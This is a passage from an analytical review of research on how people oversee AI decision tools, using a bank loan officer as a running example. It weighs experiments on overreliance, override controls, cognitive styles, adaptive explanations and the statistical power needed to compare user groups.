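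A second analysis in the paper makes the result harder to interpret. After adjusting for the task and for differences between participants, it reports that the assumptions group gave less accurate feedback than the control group. It also reports that feedback was more accurate on the tasks with planted errors. Both findings contradict the unadjusted figures. The reversals would make sense if the statistical model had mistakenly been set up to predict inaccurate feedback, but the paper does not explain them. The final groups were also uneven. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in rotation, but 60 finished in the control group and only 45 in the assumptions group. If less patient people were more likely to give up on the assumption questions, those who remained may have been unusually careful reviewers.

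Ghosh and colleagues report that participants did worse with the "what if" questions than with the assumption questions but rated them more helpful, though the difference in ratings could be chance. It is clearer that participants rated the combination of both exercises most helpful, yet it did not detectably reduce overreliance. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried both kinds of question, six preferred looking for assumptions and four preferred "what if". One interviewee had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking. When asked for an assumption, this person went back to a step in the plan and realised that the AI was relying on information the task had not supplied.

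A bank that copied this design would have to decide who writes the questions. In the experiment, a language model wrote the assumption questions for each step, and the researchers fixed them in advance. If a model's analysis leaves out the roofer's seasonal income, its list of assumptions may leave it out too. Other researchers have proposed a taxonomy of Socratic questions, which are meant to make people examine their own reasoning. Designers could try these, but they would still need to test them with planted errors to find out which ones work.

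### Building on the user's own reasoning

Answer-first designs still end with the tool's verdict, which the user must accept or reject. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared ExtendAI, an assistant that instead comments on the user's plan, with RecommendAI, which suggests what to buy and sell. In a simulated investment task, 21 participants chose among 31 funds for a cautious 40-year-old investor. Most had experience with such investments, and all used both assistants, in random order.

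With ExtendAI, participants wrote down what they planned to trade and why. A language model then returned their text with comments in bold that pointed out risks or overlaps between funds. The researchers told the model not to recommend particular funds, though it occasionally did in early tests.

| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
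| Funds examined | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Confident in the decision | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the outcome | 43% | 67% |
| Said the assistant gave new insights | 67% | 52% |

Participants looked at more of the evidence with ExtendAI than with RecommendAI, but spent about twice as long on the task, nearly half of that time writing. They were evenly divided on which tool they preferred overall. The researchers report slightly better outcomes with ExtendAI, partly because participants spread their money more evenly across countries. RecommendAI did slightly better at balancing sectors of the economy. With 21 people and no statistical tests, these differences are only suggestive. The researchers planted no errors, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice a bad comment in the middle of their own text.

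According to *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), which draws on the same experiment, feedback on a finished plan may come too late because people have already decided what to do. Only 23 per cent of participants' trades with ExtendAI departed from their written plans. Participants may have ignored good comments, or their plans may have needed little change.

At the bank, an officer might write "Refuse: income too low for the repayments". A useful comment would point out that the income figure covers only December to February and that the tax returns show higher earnings in summer. The assistant has to read the tax returns to write that comment. If it sees only the same three statements as the scoring tool, it could add a fluent paragraph supporting her mistake.

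The support can also come earlier. Reicherts and colleagues describe an aviation study in which software continuously highlighted constraints at nearby airports while pilots decided where to divert. The pilots accepted this support better than a recommended airport and relied less on bad advice. The equivalent for the loan officer would be a screen that marks the seasonal dip in each year's tax return as she reads. Other designs set out the evidence for and against each option, or have a language model argue against the AI's recommendation. One study compared recommendations, balanced evidence and challenges to the user's choice. It found advantages and disadvantages in each, but its task was simple text classification.

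### Controls for correcting the tool

An officer who has found an error also needs a way to correct it. The experiments on meals, heart sounds and plans varied what people did before their final judgment but not how they made corrections, so they can't show whether a better override or edit control would lead people to correct more errors.

In the best-known experiments on a correction control, published in 2018 by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, people predicted how well school students had done on a standardised test. They could base their predictions, and so their bonus pay, on a statistical model they knew to be imperfect, or rely entirely on their own judgment. About a third chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentile points. In another experiment, nearly as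 many people chose the model when the limit was 2 points as when it was 10. People who could make small adjustments also predicted better on average, because they stayed close to a model that was more accurate than they were.

This is evidence about underreliance. A little control made people willing to use a good model, but the researchers did not test whether people could find the cases where it was badly wrong. A tight limit on adjustments would make people feel involved but prevent them from correcting those cases. If the roofer scores 38, the bank approves loans from 50, and the officer may add at most 5 points, she cannot get his loan approved.

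| Control | What the officer does for the roofer | Possible weakness | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Approves the loan against the recommendation | The tool repeats the error on the next file | Article 14 of the AI Act requires it |
| Limited adjustment | Adds a few points to the score | The limit may be too low to change the result | Tested for willingness to use a model |
| Edit | Enters his yearly income, and the tool recalculates | She may accept the new score without further checks | Mainly argument |
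| Undo | Withdraws a decision before the letter goes out | She may take less care the first time | Mainly argument |
| Reason field | Selects "seasonal income" as her reason | Agreeing becomes quicker than overriding | Mainly argument |

Editing an input shows whether the mistake explains the recommendation, which a plain override does not. If the roofer's score rises to 61 when the officer enters his yearly income, the three winter statements were the problem. If it rises only to 40, something else in the file is lowering it, and she should find out what before approving the loan. An undo button could encourage officers who avoid unfamiliar controls to try an override, since they could reverse a mistake. Both arguments are plausible, and the bank could test them with planted errors.

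Reason fields are meant to make people feel accountable, and they give the bank a record of what the tool gets wrong. But reminding people of their responsibility may do little. In an experiment where participants chose job applicants using an AI dashboard, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023, *Check the box!*) told some participants that the system could make errors and others that they were responsible for the decision. Only the warning about errors made participants check the applicants' information more thoroughly. Participants who checked more thoroughly also tended to choose better applicants. Writing a reason demands more than reading a reminder, so reason fields could still help.

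The effect of a reason field probably depends on which decisions officers must explain. An officer who has to explain only her overrides may let wrong advice stand, as Sterz and colleagues warned. The bank could require a reason for every decision, but officers might then paste the same sentence each time. It could also ask for a reason on a random sample of files, whether or not the officer agreed with the tool. The bank could compare these rules in a test with planted errors.

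## Experiments that compare users with different cognitive styles

When a bank tests a new screen, the average result for all its officers can hide differences between them. Those differences justify separate screens only if one style group catches more planted errors with one screen and the other group catches more with the other. If a new screen helps officers low in need for cognition catch 10 percentage points more of the errors, and officers high in it 20 points more, style changes the size of the benefit, which statisticians call an interaction, but the new screen is still better for both groups.

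Extra time can also reverse the order. If the new screen takes so much longer that the bank requires a gain of at least 15 points, the old screen is the better choice for the first group and the new one for the second. The bank should set this minimum gain before it sees the results.

### How many people a comparison needs

Comparing two gains takes far more people than measuring one average gain. Suppose half of N officers see each screen, and individual results have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error, or typical error due to chance, is 2σ/√N for the average gain. The gain within each style group is measured on half as many people, and subtracting one gain from the other combines their errors. The standard error of the difference is therefore 4σ/√N, twice as large.

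Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the 5 per cent significance level, which requires an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. The table assumes a standard deviation of 25 points and style groups of equal size.

| What the bank wants to detect | Officers needed |
|---|---|
| An average gain of 15 points | About 90 |
| A 10-point difference between the groups' gains | About 780 |
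| The same difference, if the questionnaire puts one officer in five in the wrong group | About 2,200 |
| A reversal in which each group does 10 points better with its own screen, tested as a difference between gains | About 200 |
| The same reversal, tested separately in each group | About 390 |

In the last row, each test has an 80 per cent chance of success, so the chance that both succeed is 64 per cent.

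A common shortcut is to test each group separately and report that a design helped one group but not the other, as in the 2021 experiment on cognitive forcing. This is unreliable. If both groups benefit equally and each test has a 50% chance of detecting the benefit, half the time one test will detect it and the other will miss it.

### Need for cognition

The loan experiment by Cau and Spano is the study closest to the bank's situation. Its 288 participants, most of whom knew little about lending, answered six questions on need for cognition, and the researchers split them at the median score. Everyone decided on eight practice applications with feedback and then eight more without it, earning a small bonus for each right answer. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence and its 83 per cent accuracy on test data. Four more groups saw all this plus one type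 of explanation each: similar applicants, feature weights, an if-then rule or counterfactuals.

Cau and Spano found no detectable difference between people high and low in need for cognition in accuracy (p = 0.78) or in how hard they found the task (p = 0.47), although they had expected the high group to study the explanations and decide more accurately. Both groups ranked the applicant's details as most important to their decisions, the explanation second and the information about the AI's output last. A large difference in accuracy is unlikely. On a question that half the participants get right, the result is compatible with people high in need for cognition scoring between about 4 percentage points lower and 6 points higher. By contrast, the odds that participants agreed with the AI were about 3.4 times as high when it showed high confidence.

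These tests compare the two groups' overall results, so they don't show whether the groups did best with different explanations. With 48 people per screen, about 24 from each group, the experiment could have detected such a pattern only if the effect was very large.

The task may also have been too hard for style to matter. The AI was wrong on three of the eight applications, and participants overrode its wrong recommendations 23 per cent of the time on average, compared with 31 per cent for its right ones, so they could not tell good advice from bad. People who enjoy effortful thinking gain little from it here if they don't know which clues to look for. Cau and Spano suggest that the task's complexity may have hidden a difference.

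The same experiment found that counterfactuals improved accuracy, but the result (p = 0.015) did not meet the 0.01 threshold the researchers had set to account for running several tests. A later exploratory analysis gave the finding stronger support.

Earlier results on need for cognition, which Cau and Spano review, are mixed. In 2019, Millecamp and colleagues found that explanations of music recommendations made people with low need for cognition more confident in the playlists they created, and people with high need for cognition less confident. These opposite effects were on confidence, not on the quality of decisions. Their 2020 follow-up found that need for cognition had no effect on how people perceived the explanations. The results might differ because users had to open the explanations themselves in the first experiment, whereas the second always displayed them. In the maze studies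 by Vasconcelos and colleagues, need for cognition did not detectably change the effect of explanations on overreliance in the hard mazes.

A design that fails on average could still help one group and harm another. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which cognitive forcing failed. Only a comparison of the gains in each style group could show whether such a result combines gains in one group with losses in another. Cau and Spano write in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* that it is still unclear how traits such as need for cognition influence the effects of explanations. They examine the question in two experiments, one on loans and one on screening job candidates.

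### Intuitive and reflective users

Li and colleagues used the three puzzles of the Cognitive Reflection Test to class people as reflective if they solved all three and intuitive if they solved none. They asked 202 online workers to predict whether patients had diabetes from six facts, such as age and blood glucose level. One group had no AI. A second saw the AI's recommendation and confidence immediately, a third saw the recommendation after answering, and a fourth saw only a highlight on the two facts that had influenced the AI most. The AI was right 87 per cent of the time.

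Instead of counting errors, Li and colleagues estimated how far the AI moved each person. Their model assumes that people give each fact a weight and predict diabetes if H, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds 0.5:

H = sigmoid(w · x)

Here x is the list of facts and w is the list of weights. The dot means the model multiplies each fact by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function then converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. If the AI immediately recommends "diabetes" with confidence c, the weights change from w to w + cδ. If it recommends "no diabetes", they change to w − cδ. The quantity δ is the AI's "nudge", which is positive for people who move towards its advice and negative for people who move away from it.

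The nudge affected reflective people more than the others when they saw the advice immediately, and when the AI confirmed an answer they had already given. When the AI contradicted their answer, cognitive style made no detectable difference. Highlighted facts influenced intuitive people more than moderately reflective people, but not detectably more than the most reflective people. Li and colleagues suggest that reflective people had noticed how accurate the AI was.

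The experiment found no difference when the tool contradicted the user. This is the most important case for an overseer, because she may then give up a correct judgment.

The larger nudge from immediate advice could also be due to skill at recognising diabetes. The researchers could not see what these participants would have decided alone, so they used weights estimated from the group without AI. Someone who is better than average at recognising diabetes will agree more often with an AI that is right 87 per cent of the time, and the extra agreement will appear in the model as a nudge. The reflective group probably included more people with this skill, since puzzle scores partly measure skill with numbers.

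How well people understand an AI model may also depend on their cognitive style. *The Role of Cognitive Styles for Explainable AI* (Riefle, Hemmer and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 210 people on how rational and intuitive styles affect understanding under different types of explanation. It concludes that designers should tailor explanations to users' cognitive styles. That would follow if each group understood a different explanation best, but not if the same explanation was best for both and helped one group more. Even if each group did understand a different explanation best, that wouldn't show that each needs a different one to oversee the AI well. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people predicted the AI's decisions equally well with two explanations, but left far more of its errors uncorrected with one than with the other.

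### Words, pictures and faulty explanations

Some people prefer information as text, and others prefer images. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this preference matters when an AI's explanation is wrong. The 136 participants, who ranged from novices to experienced birdwatchers, each identified 12 birds from photographs. For each bird, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer with an explanation, and answered again. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive explanations either as text or as photographs of similar birds.

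Each participant saw three cases of each of these combinations:

| | Right explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | The AI names the species and gives a fitting reason | The AI names the species but gives a reason that does not fit it |
| Wrong advice | The AI names another species and gives a reason that fits that species | The AI names another species and gives a reason that does not fit that one either |

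A lending tool can also give the right advice with a wrong explanation. It might correctly recommend refusing a loan to the shop assistant who paid herself a salary, but wrongly cite a missed repayment. An officer who checks her repayment history and finds it clean may then approve the loan.

Spitzer and colleagues report that wrong explanations affected how people relied on the AI and how well the person and the AI performed together. They also report that cognitive style affected decisions with the different kinds of explanation, and they advise designers to consider individual needs. Their experiment assigned explanations at random and included wrong advice, so it came closer to the test for a reversal than the other experiments on style.

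The study still had limited power to detect an effect of cognitive style. Participants received wrong advice on only six of the 12 birds, and relative self-reliance counts only those that a participant had first identified correctly. Each person therefore provided at most six observations of whether they resisted wrong advice. The paper also sets out 18 hypotheses, six of them about cognitive style. If style had no effect and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one positive result would be 26 per cent. Before giving verbal officers a paragraph and visual officers a chart, the bank would need a repeat of the experiment to show that each group catches more errors with its matching format.

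### Sixteen experiments on design guidelines

The largest comparison of styles measured what people thought of AI products. Anderson and colleagues reanalysed experiments on 16 of the 18 guidelines for AI products that Amershi and colleagues published in 2019. The 1,016 participants, about 64 per experiment, each read descriptions of two imaginary versions of a product, such as a slide editor or an email program. One version followed a guideline and the other broke it. Participants did not use any software.

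The experiment on making clear what a system can do, for example, compared two versions of a product that offered feedback on practice presentations. One was described as commenting on speaking speed, filler words and inappropriate language, and the other only as improving the user's presentation style. Participants rated each version from 1 to 7 on ten statements, including whether they would feel in control, trust the product and find it useful. They then completed the GenderMag survey, and the researchers split them at the median on each of the five problem-solving styles.

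People generally preferred the versions that followed the guidelines, but the averages did not show how responses differed between cognitive styles. In the experiment on explanations, one version had a button for finding out why the system had acted as it did. Both risk-averse and risk-tolerant people felt more in control with the button. Without it, 61 per cent of those who did not feel in control were risk-averse, while 67 per cent of those who did were risk-tolerant. Participants never saw the explanation behind the button. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the button's presence was enough for risk-tolerant people, while risk-averse people may have needed to see the explanation itself. A cautious loan officer might similarly want to see the reason for a refusal without having to press a button.

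Anderson and colleagues found 112 differences that were not visible without dividing people by style, and sorted them into three patterns.

| Pattern | Version that breaks the guideline | Version that follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Gap closes | One group rates it lower | No detectable difference |
| Gap opens | No detectable difference | Both groups rate it higher than the other version, but one group less so |
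| Gap persists | One group rates it lower | One group rates it lower |

The 112 patterns came from 15 of the 16 experiments and covered all five styles. Attitude to risk accounted for 33 patterns, computer self-efficacy for 28, way of learning for 24, information processing for 19 and motivation for 8. In 95 of the patterns, people nearer Abi's end of the range gave the lower ratings. Of the 17 exceptions, 10 involved people who, like Tim, follow the first promising lead.

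These patterns are differences between two groups' ratings of the same product, which do not show which product is better for each group. When the ratings differ, both groups prefer the version that follows the guideline, so none of these patterns is a reversal, and a designer should still follow the guideline for everyone.

The patterns also depend on whether a gap is statistically significant, not on how much it changes. One experiment tested the guideline that a product should show information relevant to the user's current task. Risk-averse people expected to feel less productive than risk-tolerant people did, by 0.54 points with the version that broke the guideline (p = 0.031) and by 0.46 points with the version that followed it (p = 0.070). The paper counts this gap as closed, though it shrank by less than 0.1 points.

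The number of comparisons is also a problem. Sixteen experiments, five styles, ten ratings and two versions of each product allow 1,600 comparisons. If style made no difference, about 80 of them would still be significant at the 5 per cent level. The researchers tested only gaps of more than half a point, but this would have removed few false positives, because in samples this small a gap usually has to be at least that large to be significant.

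Anderson and colleagues also report p-values with a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each one by the number of tests, but their count of 112 includes differences that are significant only without it. In the experiment on relevant information, 16 of the 20 comparisons by attitude to risk were significant before the correction and 10 after it. They argue that the correction is not strictly necessary because they had stated their hypotheses in advance. But they had predicted only that some differences would appear, and any of hundreds of comparisons could have confirmed that.

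Chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole result, because it would favour neither end of the ranges. If all 17 of the findings in which Tim-like people gave lower ratings were false positives, a similar number of the other 95 might be too, but most of the 95 would still be real. However, the 95 findings are not independent, because one person's ten ratings tend to rise and fall together, and someone confident with computers is often also tolerant of risk. People who like technology may also rate technical products more highly whatever their design.

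It is also unclear how the ratings relate to oversight. Anderson and colleagues treat suspicion of a product as a bad outcome, but suspicion of the roofer's score may lead an officer to open his tax returns. A design that made risk-averse officers as trusting as their colleagues would close a gap in the ratings but could leave more errors uncaught. The researchers limit their conclusions to productivity software and call for studies in high-stakes fields.

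The experiments are more useful for finding out what bothers particular users. The version that showed relevant information felt intrusive to one risk-averse participant, who worried that it was drawing on other software and browsing history. A designer could respond by listing the tool's sources on the screen.

### Cultural differences

Psychologists have also found average differences in style between countries. Masuda and Nisbett (2001), in *Attending Holistically Versus Analytically*, showed animated underwater scenes to Japanese and American students. The Japanese students said more about the background and how things in the scene related to one another. They also recognised the animals better against the original background than against a new one, while changing the background made little difference to the Americans.

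Culture may also affect what people want from AI. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports surveys in which Chinese respondents considered it less important to control AI, and more important to feel connected with it, than European American respondents did. Overseers need control whether or not they value it, so a bank should not give staff in its Chinese branches less power to override the AI because of such a survey.

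Neither study measured whether people catch a tool's errors. A bank with branches in both countries could compare screens if it assigned them at random within each country. Even if the better screen in one country were the worse one in the other, that would not show that cognitive style was the cause, because officers in Osaka and Ohio also differ in training, language and lending rules. National averages, like gender averages, are also a poor guide to an individual officer's cognitive style.

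### Expertise and other characteristics

Researchers who measure many user characteristics at once have found few that matter. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) had 149 people use an AI system that flagged inappropriate comments and explained its decisions. Of the characteristics they examined, only age and openness, a personality trait that includes curiosity about new ideas, influenced how well people actually understood the system. The researchers question whether personalising explanations to such fine-grained differences is worthwhile. Their sample was too small to rule out modest effects, but testing more characteristics also makes it more likely that one or two will appear to matter by chance.

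Expertise is more clearly connected with catching errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to the standard categories for likelihood of cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
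|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was right, but it made a difference of 26 points when the suggestion was wrong. The size of that gap is uncertain because only five of the radiologists were very experienced. Expertise gave limited protection, since even the very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell by 37 points when the suggestion was wrong.

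Dratsch and colleagues did not measure cognitive style, so their experiment cannot show whether style or experience matters more among people doing the same job. But it suggests a possible reason for the weak results on style. An experienced radiologist can judge the mammogram independently of the AI, while someone who enjoys thinking but lacks that experience may have no way to check the AI's suggestion. Many of the experiments on style tested people who knew little about the task.

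The mammography experiment used a single interface, so it doesn't show that novices and experts need different ones. Wolczynski and colleagues came closer with an experiment in which an AI withheld some of its advice. Self-rated experts seemed to respond differently from everyone else, but none of the advice was wrong. To test for a reversal in oversight, the bank could repeat that comparison with planted errors and group its officers by how many errors they caught in an earlier test.

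## One interface for everyone, or one fitted to each user

There is little firm evidence that matching screens to officers' cognitive styles helps them catch more errors, but a bank still has to decide how to allow for differences in style. It can build one screen meant to work for everyone, let officers set the level of detail and the pace themselves, or install software that infers each officer's style and adjusts the screen to suit.

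In the roofer's case, a single screen might give every officer a one-line reason for the refusal, followed by a list of the documents the tool used. If the screen had settings, an officer could ask for the full reasoning or hide the recommendation until she has read the file. An adaptive system might record that she usually closes explanations within seconds, then shorten them or make them harder to close.

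### One design for the whole range

The best argument for a single design is that one screen can often serve several cognitive styles. If the screen gives a short reason first and then the full reasoning, an officer who reads everything can keep reading, and a colleague who follows the first lead can click straight to the tax returns. The bank doesn't have to identify each officer's style. It tests and teaches only one screen, and when it investigates a missed error, it knows what the officer saw.

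The objection to a single interface is that some features can't be combined. For example, the recommendation appears either before or after the officer commits to an answer. If two groups of users catch the most errors with opposite arrangements, a single interface leaves one group catching fewer than it could.

An invented example shows how much the bank could gain by matching screens to people. Two groups of equal size catch these shares of planted errors:

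| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60% | 50% |
| Group 2 | 60% | 75% |

If everyone uses B, officers catch 62.5 per cent of the errors on average. If each group uses its better interface, they catch 67.5 per cent. But the bank has to sort its officers with a test of style, and the test will put some of them in the wrong group. If it is right with probability p for both groups, the results are:

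Group 1: 60p + 50(1 − p) = 50 + 10p

Group 2: 75p + 60(1 − p) = 60 + 15p

Average: 55 + 12.5p

Matching beats giving everyone B only when p exceeds 0.6. Sorting officers by coin toss would give 61.25 per cent, which is worse than not sorting them.

A questionnaire with a reliability of 0.7, split at the median, would label about 82 per cent of people correctly if its only fault were random measurement error. Officers would then catch 65.2 per cent of the errors, so the bank would get a little over half the possible gain. Group 1's catch rate would rise from 50 to about 58 per cent, but group 2's would fall from 75 to about 72 per cent because some of its members would lose the screen that suited them.

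The bank could catch more errors by giving B to officers with scores near the middle. An officer who has probability q of belonging to group 1 can expect to catch 75 − 25q per cent of the errors with B and 60 per cent with A, so she should get A only if q is above 0.6.

The bank could also spend the money on improving B. If a redesign raised group 1 from 50 to 60 per cent with B and left group 2 at 75, the average would be 67.5 per cent, the same as with perfect matching, and nobody would have to take a test.

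### Settings that the user controls

A bank officer may know that she is tired today or that she has twenty years' experience with builders' accounts, neither of which a cognitive-style questionnaire covers. If she controls the interface settings, she can ask for more detail on an unfamiliar trade and less on a familiar one, and the bank doesn't need to keep a record of her personality.

People who would benefit from more information may never ask for it. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, sometimes showed AI advice only if people clicked a button. People high in need for cognition clicked it 52 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for people low in it. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*,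 asked nine students why they had never opened an explanation. Four saw no need for one, three hadn't noticed the button and two didn't want the distraction. Many officers will keep the default settings, so the default needs as much testing as a single design for everyone would.

Officers may also choose the screen they like over the one that helps them. *Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which conference attendees preferred visual explanations of a system's recommendations to written ones, but the kind they preferred was not always the most effective. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, people's opinion of an AI adviser doesn't always match how much they rely on it. It gives the example of radiologists who rated identical advice lower when it was labelled as coming from AI, although the label changed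 neither their accuracy nor how much they relied on the advice.

The formula for sorting officers also applies when they choose for themselves, with p as the chance that an officer picks the interface that is better for her. In the 2020 experiment with photographs of meals, 63 per cent of people preferred the explanation that left more of the AI's errors uncorrected. If officers chose correctly only 37 per cent of the time, they would catch 59.6 per cent of the errors, fewer than if the bank had imposed either interface on everyone.

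Officers would choose better if they knew their own results. Suppose each officer tries both interfaces, with 20 planted errors on each, and keeps the one on which she catches more. By a rough calculation, officers would pick the right interface 74 per cent of the time in group 1 and 84 per cent in group 2. On average, they would then catch about 65 per cent of errors, almost the same as with the questionnaire, and the bank wouldn't have to assume that cognitive style explained anyone's result.

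### Explanations in a tutoring system

Automatic adaptation can reach people who never open the settings. In the experiments below, however, researchers measured traits with questionnaires. They tested the effect of fitting a design to a trait without testing whether software could infer that trait.

Conati and colleagues studied a tutoring system that teaches students an algorithm and gives them hints when they seem to be learning little. Some students could also open explanations of why they had received a hint. The 24 who did so achieved 49 per cent of their possible improvement, compared with 45 per cent for the 17 who had only the hints. This difference could easily be due to chance.

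Results varied with conscientiousness, a personality trait that includes being organised and diligent. Less conscientious students tended to learn more with explanations, while more conscientious students tended to learn less (p = 0.035). A reversal like this would justify two designs, but the researchers tested 11 characteristics. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, there would be a 43 per cent chance of at least one result significant at the 5 per cent level. The researchers also excluded six students who could have opened the explanations but never did. They couldn't exclude similar students from the other group, so the two groups may have differed in more than the explanations.

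The same study found that people low in need for cognition spent less time on explanations. Bahel and colleagues therefore built a version for students low in both traits. The first page of the explanation opened automatically with each hint, and students who closed it within 27 seconds saw a prompt to reconsider. The analysis included only students with low scores, 20 of whom used this version and 16 the original.

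| | Original | Personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Time looking at explanations, per hint | 6.6 seconds | 34.1 seconds |
| Share of possible improvement achieved | 20% | 70% |

The automatic opening probably caused most of the difference, since seven of the ten students who saw the message dismissed it. Students rated the personalised explanations somewhat more distracting and confusing, though these differences could be due to chance. The gain in learning is surprisingly large for such a small change to the screen, so other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

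Bahel and colleagues included no students with high scores, so their experiment cannot show that only students with low scores should get the personalised version. If all students learned more when the explanation opened automatically, the system could use that design for everyone and would not need a questionnaire. The earlier result on conscientiousness suggests that some students might learn less this way, but finding out would require a comparison that includes them.

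### Learning when to give which help

Buçinca and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from experience which actions bring the highest reward. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person with particular goals, preferences and health problems. A simulated AI could give no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation with an explanation only on request.

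The researchers first gave 142 people a varied mixture of these kinds of help. From the results they built a table with a value, Q, for each kind of help in each of 64 situations. A situation combined the person's need for cognition (high or low), the consideration that decided the case, whether the AI was right, the person's record on similar cases, and their score on a short test at the start. After each recorded answer, the software updated the table:

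Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the situation, a is the kind of help, and r is the reward. max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best help in the next situation, α sets how far one answer moves the estimate, and γ sets how much later rewards count. In the version designed for accuracy, the reward was a right answer and γ was 0, so Q estimated how often people answered correctly with that help in that situation. The software gave whichever help had the highest Q. Another version, designed to improve learning, rewarded right answers on later questions that people answered without AI.

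In experiments with 316 and 964 people, people high and low in need for cognition both answered more questions correctly with the accuracy version than with a screen that always showed a recommendation and explanation. In the first experiment, people high in need for cognition were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent without help and 71 per cent for the AI alone. In the second, people low in need for cognition reached 77 per cent with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time.

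The learning version had less effect. In the first experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more with it than with the accuracy version, but not detectably more than with the fixed screen. In the larger experiment, it had no detectable advantage over any other version.

The success of the accuracy version is weak evidence for fitting help to cognitive style. The researchers included whether the AI was right in the software's input, and the software often withheld the AI's help when the AI was wrong. A bank with that information would correct the wrong recommendations instead. The best help for accuracy also didn't differ detectably between the two need-for-cognition groups (p = 0.10), and nobody received the version made for the other group, so the whole gain may have come from adapting help to the case rather than to the user. Where the AI was wrong, the table also rested on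 an average of fewer than seven answers for each combination of situation and help.

Someone also has to choose the goal of any adaptive system. In the second experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations, but they also followed the AI's mistakes more often (p = 0.04 for each result). A bank that adopted explanations alone might have more skilled officers by next year but wrongly refuse more applications in the meantime.

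### A language model that adapts its explanations

*An LLM's Attempts to Adapt to Diverse Software Engineers' Problem-Solving Styles* reports an experiment in which a language model explained short programs in COBOL, an old programming language, to 53 software engineers who didn't know it. The researchers assigned each engineer to one of the five GenderMag styles. Each engineer saw a standard explanation, one adapted to their own end of that style's range, and a deliberately mismatched one adapted to the opposite end. They rated each explanation on 16 questions about topics such as trust, mental effort and usefulness. The researchers counted a rating as changed if a group's average moved by at least a tenth of the scale.

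| Style | Matched explanation | Mismatched explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Way of learning | Better for both ends | Better for tinkerers |
| Computer self-efficacy | Better for less confident engineers | Worse for both ends |
| Attitude to risk | Better for risk-tolerant engineers | No clear change |
| Information processing | Worse for those who gather everything first | No clear change |
| Motivation | Worse, mainly for those who enjoy technology | Worse for both ends |

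Matching explanations to engineers' motivations created a new unfairness. The standard explanations had mostly disadvantaged engineers who use technology to get a task done. After the adaptation, all the remaining gaps disadvantaged those who enjoy technology for its own sake. Their explanations opened with greetings for technology or COBOL enthusiasts, and one engineer objected that an enthusiast wouldn't need the explanation.

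Mismatched explanations could also do more harm than matched ones did good. Among less confident engineers, matched explanations raised six ratings and lowered one, while mismatched explanations raised one and lowered 11. In such cases, adaptation is worthwhile only if the system identifies people's styles very accurately.

Fitting explanations to how engineers learn was the most successful adaptation, but the results also support a single design. Explanations written for engineers who like a set process raised 12 ratings in that group and 10 among engineers who prefer to tinker. The version written for tinkerers raised 11 of the tinkerers' ratings, so they would have been almost as well off if everyone had been given the process version.

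The study had only about ten engineers per style, split between its two ends, so many of these changes could be due to chance. The researchers did no significance tests and didn't test whether anyone understood the programs better. One engineer admitted that a friendly greeting had improved their opinion of the explanation, so higher ratings may not mean better understanding.

### Profiling staff

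Software that infers an officer's style would have to record what she reads, how long she takes and what she skips. Her manager could use the same records to decide whom to promote. Buçinca and colleagues warn that data on people's skill or motivation to think could lead to discrimination at work. They argue that users should set the system's goals and decide which of their characteristics it may track.

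A bank could follow the advice on tracking by making style scores voluntary and keeping them from managers. Letting officers alone decide the goals is harder to justify, because oversight exists partly to protect applicants, who have no say in how the officer's screen works.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines profiling to include automated analysis of a person's performance at work. A bank would need a legal basis for such profiling, and European data protection authorities doubt that employees can freely consent to something their employer wants. The records could also reveal more than cognitive style, since slow reading may be a sign of dyslexia. If the software mistook slow reading for a dislike of detail and shortened the explanations, the officer would have less to read, and the new records would seem to confirm that the officer dislikes detail.

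Adapting the screen to the case avoids most of these problems. The bank could show an extra warning whenever the tool has estimated a self-employed applicant's income from less than a full year of statements. Every officer who opened the roofer's file would see it, and the software would need no information about the officer.

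## Observation of tools in daily use

In most of the experiments described so far, participants worked alone for a single session, without a queue of cases, colleagues to ask or a manager counting their overrides. A loan officer has all three and may use the same tool for years. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), which examines a child welfare agency, argues that researchers have to spend time in such workplaces because organisational pressure, lack of time and scarce resources affect how people make decisions.

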